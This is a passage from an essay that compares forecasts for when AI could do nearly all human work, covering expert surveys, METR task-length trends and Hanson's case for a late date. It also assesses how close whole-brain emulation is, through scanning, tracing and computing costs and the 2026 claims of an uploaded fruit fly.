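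People who work at those companies expect faster progress than outsiders. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and American adults. More than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see new systems first, but their company's value depends on AI improving quickly and their jobs are unusually suited to today's AI, so their answers are hard to apply to the rest of the economy.

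### Why the wording changes the answer

The survey's two questions are almost equivalent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed predicted that machines would reach the milestone for occupations 56 years after the one for tasks in the latest round, and 69 years after it in the round before. AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large.

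In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that many respondents expect the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it mostly unused for generations. For much of that time, the AI would also be doing AI research better than people can.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains the difference between the two dates by citing psychology research. It shows that people who think about something in the abstract rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, but notice the obstacles when they think about a particular case. The phrase "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons, plumbers and judges. If he is right, the later date is the better estimate, because respondents were thinking about more of the difficulties when they gave it.

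Respondents may also have answered the occupations question as if it asked when machines *will* replace workers, although the definition only requires that someone could build machines able to do so. If so, the later date includes time for companies to adopt the technology and for regulators to allow it. The date would then be a less accurate answer to the survey question but more relevant to Hanson, whose argument depends on machines actually doing the work.

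Neither explanation establishes which date is right. The gap shows that the researchers have no settled view of the date, so a change of a few years between rounds deserves little weight.

### A panel of experts and a public forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of all kinds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks. A system still qualifies if it costs up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

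The Institute first asked for the probability that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen *if* it happens, and the median answer was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. To include it, we multiply:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
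- by 2050, 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057 and just under 80% by 2095. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability distribution for a future event, and it combines the submissions into a single forecast. Its median date for the "first general AI system" is in the early 2030s. The system must pass a fixed set of tests, such as holding a long conversation that human judges can't tell from a person's, and assembling a model car from instructions. Fixed tests are easier to judge than a vote of experts, but a system could pass all of them and still be unable to run a farm or a hospital ward. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be more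 excited about it than most people are. Metaculus's date is roughly 25 years earlier than the overall median of the Institute's panel, and much of the difference probably comes from the easier target.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The earliest dates mostly come from a trend rather than a poll. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and works out how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

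Time horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled about every four months since, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the same model's horizon is only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

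The next table extends both figures from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| Length of task and success rate | Doublings needed | If each takes four months | If each takes seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A month, half the time | 3.4 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| A year, half the time | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| A month, 80% of the time | 5.8 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
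| A year, 80% of the time | 9.3 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |

The dates vary little because the growth is exponential. Even a much stricter standard and the slower doubling time push the date in the last row only to 2031. The dates depend mostly on the assumption that the doubling continues at all, and we can't tell from a trend in software tasks whether it will, or whether it applies to other jobs.

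The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the task-length trend with a model of how AI could speed up AI research. In an April 2026 update, its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that task length doubles every four to four and a half months. The speed-up is the least certain part. Extra machine researchers would add little if AI research mainly needs more computing power, but progress could become extremely fast if it mainly needs more ideas.

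Scott Alexander mostly accepts the group's forecasts and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate is that it will take another ten years before AI actually does half of these jobs. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread in the same way, and he thinks AI is spreading faster so far. Adding his medians gives a date of about 2044, which is more useful for Hanson's question than 2034.

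### What the tests leave unmeasured

Wiblin gives four reasons not to read METR's trend as a forecast of when human work will end. We can express two of them as delays. The people METR times have never seen the software before, and he suggests that someone who worked on it every day might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Cutting a model's horizon to a tenth delays the trend by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the recent pace. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds at least 2.4 doublings for Mythos Preview, or about nine and a half months. Together the delays total about two years.

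But more doublings may not fix another reliability problem as neatly. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of a length that a model completes half the time, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company can't dismiss its staff if the AI always fails at a third of what they do.

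Wiblin's other two reasons concern the tasks that METR measures, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. AI companies train models by having them attempt many such tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds, so models improve fastest where results are easy to check. The companies have also concentrated on programming, because it is profitable and helps them build better AI, but programming is only one part of AI research, let alone of the economy.

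Messier work is difficult to test. Wiblin describes attempts including simulated vending machine businesses, groups of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that AI still struggles to run a business, and considers how quickly this will change one of the main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and METR's software tasks can't measure it, but a shrinking population will need builders and nurses as well as programmers.

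### The case for a much later date

Hanson estimates that human-level AI will probably take until about 2150. That is roughly 124 years' worth of innovation away, well beyond the limit in his central case, so by his figures innovation would pause first. His date also covers brain emulation, which he thinks is slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

This view is based partly on researchers' estimates of past progress. Hanson asks researchers how much of the distance to human level their own subfield has covered in the last twenty years. If a researcher answers 10%, for example, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same pace. The answers he received implied at least another century, and perhaps several. Hanson trusts these estimates more than direct forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because a researcher who has worked on a problem for twenty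 years knows in detail what nobody has managed to solve.

Hanson also points out that impressive demonstrations have misled people many times. In the 1960s, researchers thought that a machine that could play chess well would be able to do anything. In 1983 he read about new AI systems, concluded that human-level AI must be close, and left graduate school to spend nine years in AI research. He admits in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that he was "quite wrong", and adds that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He argues that we underestimate how much machinery our minds contain because they feel simple to us.

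His third argument is that most progress, in locomotives as in computer science, comes from many small improvements rather than big leaps. Suppose that human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If a single discovery could produce it, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, including next year. If it requires thousands of small improvements, an early surprise is far less likely. Hanson thinks it will require many such improvements, because minds seem to work by combining many specialised tools.

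Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, doubts that large language models can ever reach human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mostly on text learns how people describe the world but not how the world behaves, which it would need to know to plan and act. He favours systems that learn to predict physical events, for example from video.

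Many researchers share at least part of this doubt. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19% were confident that existing methods are enough. These percentages are rough because the poll was small and run by a trade publication.

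Another argument for slower progress is economic, and similar to the one Jones makes about past American growth. AI has improved partly because companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and that growth can't continue at the same rate. Wiblin reports that the world's available AI computing power triples every year, but the number of machines able to print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. He puts AI companies' investment in 2026 at around $600 billion, which would exceed world output within eight years if it doubled every year. Alexander expects a shortage of computing power from about 2028. If AI hasn't reached human level when growth in these inputs slows, the remaining progress could take much longer than current trends imply.

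### How recent results bear on the slow case

Hanson said he would start to worry about AI replacing people once AI earned a large share of what the economy pays for work. This share can be measured, so his view is easier to test than most. When he wrote, the share was very small and rising very slowly.

The share is still small. Wiblin expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, about 0.2% of world output. But the share is no longer rising slowly. The companies' revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the six months before he recorded his episode in July. It would have to double about seven more times to reach a quarter of world output. Extending the recent rate that far would be unreasonable, since Anthropic's revenue alone would then equal world output in 2028. Still, Hanson's measure should show this kind of growth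 if AI were becoming a real substitute for labour. The growth also distinguishes the current boom from earlier ones, in which people mainly pointed to demonstrations.

Expert opinion has also changed in a way Hanson didn't expect. He said in 2019 that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was nearly at human level. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years, though we don't know how experienced they were, and Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI than replacing nearly all workers.

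Asking researchers about twenty years of progress has two weaknesses of its own. Hanson acknowledges that past progress is a guide only while the tools, people and incentives stay similar, and all three have changed greatly since he first used this method. Researchers also can't know what fraction of the way to human-level AI they have come unless they know how much research it requires, and Hanson says we don't have a good sense of that.

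His prediction that progress would be gradual, without leaps, looks better so far, though it has come much faster than he expected. METR's trend is fairly smooth, and the coding agents that surprised many programmers in late 2025 seem to have come from more data and computing power rather than from a single discovery.

The same episode is evidence against one version of LeCun's argument, at least for programming. According to Wiblin, sceptics in 2025 had said that useful agents would need breakthroughs such as the ability to keep learning on the job or an internal model of how the world works. The agents became useful without either. But most jobs involve more unfamiliar situations and more contact with the physical world than programming does, so LeCun's argument remains largely untested for them.

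Readers of Hanson's blog asked him in 2026 whether he had changed his estimate, because some of his recent posts seemed to treat advanced AI as closer. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied in the comments only that the post was not about timescales. It is unclear whether he still holds to 2150 with the same confidence, or has given it up.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The main forecasts have changed a lot, though none of the predicted dates has arrived. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013. Their paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports even odds of human-level AI between about 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' respondents gave a later date in 2016 but have since returned to the early 2040s. The two groups' forecasts aren't directly comparable because the definitions and samples differed. Within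 AI Impacts' own surveys, however, the date moved 19 years closer in eight years, mostly in the year after ChatGPT's release.

A well-informed forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier. When a forecast keeps moving in one direction, the forecasters have probably been reacting too slowly to evidence. Another possibility, as Hanson would suggest, is that a few striking products made everyone more excited and the dates will move later again.

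Forecasts of narrower achievements give a better test because some can already be checked. In the 2023 round, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years to solve a famous problem such as those with a Millennium Prize, VentureBeat reports. Within three years, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which Wiblin counts among the main new evidence of 2026. Top journals publish results of that kind, so the first forecast was almost certainly many years too late.

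The Institute's panel made a similar error over a much shorter period. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, which is about six months at the recent pace or ten at the older one.

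AI progress has also surprised individual experts. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool and said he had never felt so far behind in his own profession.

These recent forecasts all underestimated AI, while the older ones that Hanson collects overestimated it. The recent forecasts were about specific tasks with easily checked results, which AI has repeatedly mastered sooner than experts expected. The older forecasters took success at one such task, like chess, as a sign that machines would soon do everything else. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to pass the next test of mathematics or programming sooner than experts forecast, but to bring forward the expected date for replacing whole occupations by much less.

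### The forecasts on one scale

The final table puts the forecasts together. Only some of the forecasters gave enough information to calculate a probability for 2095.

| Forecast | What must exist | Even chance | Probability by 2095 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | A system that passes a set of tests | early 2030s | Far above 50% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Above 75% |
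| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | AI able to do every task | 2042 | Well above 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | about 2057 | Just under 80% |
| Adamczewski, 2023 answers | A combination of AI Impacts' two questions | about 2075 | About 71% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | AI able to do every occupation | 2098 | Just under 50% |
| Hanson | AI that matches most people in every kind of thinking | 2150 | About 26% |

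Two of these rows are partly estimated. Adamczewski's combined figures are 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and the table uses a straight line between them. Hanson gave no probability for 2095, but he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years. If we assume no chance before the early 2050s and a constant annual chance after that, a median of 2150 implies about 26% by 2095.

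The definition about occupations is closest to what Hanson's argument requires. It includes physical work, and the machines must be cheaper than people. A society running out of workers needs to fill whole jobs, which is harder than completing the separate tasks within them. The definition is somewhat too strict, since an economy could keep growing if machines did nearly all jobs and people did the rest. The Institute's AGI could be too expensive for ordinary jobs even if it met every other requirement, and a shortage of manual workers would remain. It might still be enough to keep research going, because a good scientist could be worth several times the usual cost.

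The closest definition therefore has the latest date in the surveys, which suggests AI may come too late to prevent the pause. But the researchers answered in December 2024, before the agents and mathematical results of the past two years, and they contradicted themselves by giving a much earlier date for essentially the same achievement. Adamczewski's figure of about 71% is a better summary of what they believed, and it should probably be higher now. A 75% to 85% chance that machines will be able to do nearly all work by 2095 seems reasonable, with most of that probability before 2060. That leaves about a one in five chance that seventy years of ordinary progress would not be enough.

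The shrinking economy matters only for the later dates. If AI needs progress that would normally take until 2042, it arrives in 2042, because the economy in Hanson's central case is still growing then. Progress that would normally take until 2065 arrives in about 2067. But the 72 years of progress that would normally take until 2098 would take until about 2312. If the population instead peaked in 2084, as the UN projects, and the halving time stayed the same, that progress would be complete around 2103, about two centuries earlier.

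## When whole-brain emulation might be possible

To emulate a brain, researchers would copy a mind that already works instead of working out how to make one, as they must to build human-level AI. Nobody can yet make the measurements needed for such a copy.

To emulate a brain, researchers must preserve and scan it, trace its wiring, infer how each cell and connection behaves, run the resulting model, and check it against a living animal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far neuroscientists have got in worms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies, mice and people.

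### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

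The project's revised summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum standard. A model must:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of the synapses, the connections between neurons (the whole map is a connectome)
- distinguish between types of cell
- represent each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires, ignoring the cell's shape
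- run finely enough in time to capture spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send

"Nearly all" meant 90% of neurons in the full report, and means 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the summary.

A model can meet this minimum standard without being accurate or able to learn. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons (2026), who led the 2025 project, argues that an emulation should also include hormones and similar signals, and the way activity changes the brain's wiring. He says no existing model meets all his requirements. They suit Hanson's argument better than the minimum standard does, because an emulation that can't remember new instructions would be of little use as a worker.

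| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten individuals | About half | 136 neurons that steer a crawling virtual worm |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% | Circuits for eye movement and swimming |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Whole brain of simplified neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
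| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% | Small samples in hospital patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Researchers fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. The method works much the same way for every species, and fixed tissue doesn't change, so researchers can take years to finish. But the method destroys the brain, so they can't go back for anything they missed. They will probably miss something, because electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, which partly determines its strength.

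The main obstacle is the size of the human brain. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which estimated that imaging one mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, or about 100 microscope-years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The memo's author made many of its rough estimates with an AI model's help.

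A newer method, expansion microscopy, could make this much faster. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it to up to twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and dyes can show which molecules are there. The memo estimates that imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years if someone can combine the fastest of these microscopes with the most detailed labelling, which nobody has yet done.

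Tracing has been even more expensive than imaging. Software often breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct the errors. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Experts working on the cubic millimetre of human cortex needed more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

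AI has helped most with this step. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025, cuts the human work about 80-fold, according to Schons. An 80-fold cut to the figure for human cortex would still leave nearly two million person-years of work. The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make the errors rarer by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that it shows up in its own colour. Schons reports that many experts expect software to do nearly all of the checking before long.

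### What a map of a human brain would cost

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price heading towards $1 by 2030. At a given price per neuron, a map of a human brain would cost:

| Price per neuron | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
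| --- | --- |
| $16,500 | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $860 billion |
| $1 | $86 billion |
| 10 cents | $8.6 billion |
| 1 cent | $860 million |

At $1, the map would cost about a seventh of what Wiblin expects AI companies to invest in 2026, but nobody would pay for it at $100.

The price would have to fall much faster than it has in the past to reach $1 by 2030. Between 1986 and 2025, it halved about every five years. At that rate, it would reach $1 around 2060 and one cent around 2095, when Hanson's seventy years end.

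Automatic proofreading is the best reason to expect costs to fall faster. The Wellcome report estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. If PATHFINDER cuts the proofreading cost 80-fold, the total would be roughly $300–560 million, or $4 to $8 per neuron. Schons thinks the newest methods together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron.

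Even then, $86 billion may be too low for a human brain, because a human neuron takes up two to three times as much tissue as a mouse neuron. Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. These prices cover only the wiring.

### Working out how the cells behave

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how quickly each one recovers after firing or how strongly it affects its neighbours. Neuroscientists estimate these properties by recording living brains, and they have made much less progress on this than on mapping the wiring.

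Electrodes can detect every spike, but usually in no more than a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also give neurons a fluorescent protein that lights up when the neurons are active, and film them through a microscope. This captures far more cells, but often at only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to tell individual spikes apart. Nobody has recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. Even the worm is difficult to record, because its head swings from side to side as it crawls and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

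In the 1980s, researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now image a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. By Schons's estimate, a full recording would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a person. *At a glance* estimates that data collection has grown about fivefold per decade. At that rate, it would take about 40 years to reach the mouse figure and 85 to reach the human one. The 1980s and current figures above imply faster growth, about twelvefold per decade, which would shorten those times to about 26 and 55 years.

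Neither trend is likely to continue that far, because light doesn't pass cleanly through thick tissue and every electrode damages the tissue it goes through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose that researchers measure both wiring and activity in small animals, learn to predict activity from wiring, and then apply the rule to larger brains for which they have only the wiring and some information about molecules.

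No one knows whether this will work, and there is some evidence against relying on wiring alone. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A zebrafish larva may provide a better test. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours, then scanned the same brain. Schons expected its connectome to be ready in 2026.

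Learning is even harder to capture. Synapses change over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. Nobody can watch these changes in the same synapses throughout a living brain as it learns, because methods sharp enough to show them destroy the tissue. Most models leave the changes out. According to the 2026 memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a memory.

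Small errors here could matter a lot, since antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect learning or mood through molecular changes. One way to find the rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and examine their molecules at set times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, so learning is the most uncertain part of any forecast for emulation.

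### Running the model

Computers are a smaller obstacle. The summary of the 2025 report estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory, and a human brain one to three petabytes, about a thousand times as much. Schons converts this to about 20 graphics processors (the chips that also run AI) for a mouse and 20,000 for a person, assuming simple models of neurons.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 of these chips. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from each other. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and used only about a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. The run showed that a computer can handle that many neurons, but the model was far from an emulation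 of anyone's brain.

An emulation also has to be cheap enough to employ. If chips cost $30,000 each, 20,000 of them cost $600 million. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) suggests that emulations begin to compete with human workers at around $1 million each. Computing would have to become 600 times cheaper, which would take about 23 years if prices halved every two and a half years, or 46 if they halved every five. At the faster rate, an emulation finished around 2050 would be affordable almost immediately.

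### The fly and mouse claims of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, next to an animation of its brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few output neurons, which Eon chose by hand, and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate model of the body, already trained to walk, carries out these commands. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to do this, and Eon's model includes none of them.

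Eon's fly emulation, which uses a real connectome and simplified neurons, meets part of the minimum standard. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that it covers over 125,000 neurons, or about 90% of the 139,255 in the connectome. That is right at the full report's threshold but below the 95% in the summary. The underlying brain model also leaves out differences in cell shape and in how chemical signals act, so it captures little of the variety among cells.

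The more serious problem is that the fly's behaviour is poor evidence about its brain. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that shows the same problem. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to match the worm's outputs to the fly's muscles, and the fly walked. A convincing test would have to show that the real connectome does better than a random one, and that the model responds as a fly does when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

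Eon has partly conceded this. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report and now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it isn't a full copy of a fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* names Hanson as an adviser to Eon and reports that he reposted another adviser's complaint that Eon shouldn't have claimed an upload without very good evidence.

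Emulating a mouse brain is still only a plan. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Eon wants to emulate a whole one within two years. The minimum standard requires an accurate connectome, and the main American public programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon would have to map a brain far faster than that and then work out how its cells behave, which is harder.

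### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model that draws random values for each uncertain quantity and repeats this 100,000 times. Each draw gives one possible future, and the spread of the results gives a probability distribution. The inputs are:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons
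- the budget for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
- the future price of computing, from curves that Sandberg fitted to past data and that eventually level off
- the year when serious work on scanning starts, at some point in the thirty years after 2014
- the time scanning then takes, about ten years with a standard deviation of ten
- the time it takes to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of thirty years

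Emulation arrives when the last requirement is in place. Suppose that in one draw scanning research starts in 2030 and takes 12 years, understanding the scans takes 25 years from the same start date, and computers become good enough in 2048. Scanning is ready in 2042, but the neuroscience isn't ready until 2055, so emulation arrives then.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of computing data, and again with prices that fall at a steady rate forever.

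| Assumption about computing | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Futures where computers never suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First data set, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Newer data set, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Steady fall in price | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none |

The newer data set gives a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040. The dates in the first two rows leave out the futures where emulation never arrives. If we count those, the median for the newer data moves from 2064 to about 2072, and with the first data set the probability of emulation never reaches 50%.

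In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the first version, mainly because Sandberg's curves force the price of computing towards a permanent floor, which it approaches by about 2040. The third row removes the floor, but its dates are much later because a steady curve fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster progress after 2000.

Newer evidence has made several of Sandberg's inputs out of date. Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of his modelled futures, and scanning in only 8%, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider a lack of biological data the main barrier. Sandberg assumed that computers would have enough storage long before they had enough processing power, but for large brains, memory and the connections between chips are now more limiting than processing power. The ten years he allowed for scanning looks too short, since the Wellcome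 report allowed up to 17 years for a single mouse. He also set no budget for scanning, which could cost far more than the computers.

These corrections work in opposite directions, since computers should be ready sooner than the model assumes, and scans later. The time neuroscience will need was a guess in 2014 and still is. Sandberg says the results mostly reflect his own guesses, so the model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting dates.

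### Current forecasts

The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, said in May 2026 that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". It expects full emulations of the zebrafish larva and fruit fly in three to eight years. One of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, and Schons also estimates three to eight years, so the forecasts are not independent.

Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. The first human emulation could follow by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these figures optimistic, and they depend on success with a small brain first. He allows that the mouse could take ten years longer, the human 20 to 50 years longer, and that costs could be ten times as high.

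Some neuroscientists are more cautious. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that much of the fly research community thought an upload was probably decades away. Part of the difference comes from the article's standard for an upload, which must be able to do everything the original fly could, for as long as it runs.

Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first human emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. Hanson's ems are copies of particular people, and much of their value comes from skills those people already have. A generic brain might have to learn everything from scratch, if it could learn at all. A human emulation in the late 2040s might therefore still be some way from being able to do a job.

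### Emulation or AI first

Human-level AI is much more likely than brain emulation to come first. The 2025 project estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and that basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year worldwide. AI companies are investing roughly a thousand times as much. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is also later than many forecasts for human-level AI.

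Hanson thinks emulation is slightly more likely than AI to come first, so the 2026 memo goes too far in claiming that essentially everyone who has thought about the question expects AI first. Emulation could come first if AI stalled for decades, perhaps because LeCun is right about language models, while neuroscience kept advancing. But if AI stalled because computing stopped getting cheaper, emulations would stay expensive too. A 10% to 20% chance that emulation comes first seems reasonable.

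AI is already speeding up emulation, but Schons doubts that it can speed up the whole process nearly as much as it has sped up tracing. Many steps involve handling tissue and have to happen in order. If a project needs 12 years of analysis and 8 years of laboratory work, using AI to make the analysis ten times faster would cut the total from 20 years to 9.2, making the project only about twice as fast.

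Human-level AI could do much more, because it could also design the experiments and run the laboratories. The memo estimates that emulation would still take at least about a year after human-level AI arrived, because neurons in a dish need months to mature, preparing a brain takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before they destroyed a human brain. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion. These estimates assume that AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, so several years may be more realistic. By then, AI would already be doing the research that Hanson fears will stop.

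Emulation therefore matters to his argument mainly because it might succeed if AI doesn't. In the previous section, the chance that seventy years of ordinary progress wouldn't produce human-level AI was about one in five. If emulation succeeded in 40% of those cases, the chance that neither arrived would fall to about one in eight. The 40% is only a judgement, which allows for the possibility that whatever held back AI would also hold back emulation.

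### Finishing an emulation during the pause

Schons and Sandberg both assume that research continues normally, so we can convert their dates as we did for AI. The table shows the converted dates for Hanson's central case.

| Forecast for human emulation | Date with normal progress | Years' worth of innovation from 2026 | Date in Hanson's central case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schons, optimistic | about 2048 | 22 | about 2048 |
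| Sandberg, newer data, median | 2064 | 38 | 2066 |
| Schons, 20 years later | about 2068 | 42 | 2072 |
| Sandberg, newer data, 75% | 2080 | 54 | 2100 |
| Schons, 50 years later | about 2098 | 72 | 2312 |
| Sandberg, steady price fall, median | 2115 | 89 | not until the economy grows again |

Schons's range alone runs from before the peak to almost three centuries from now.

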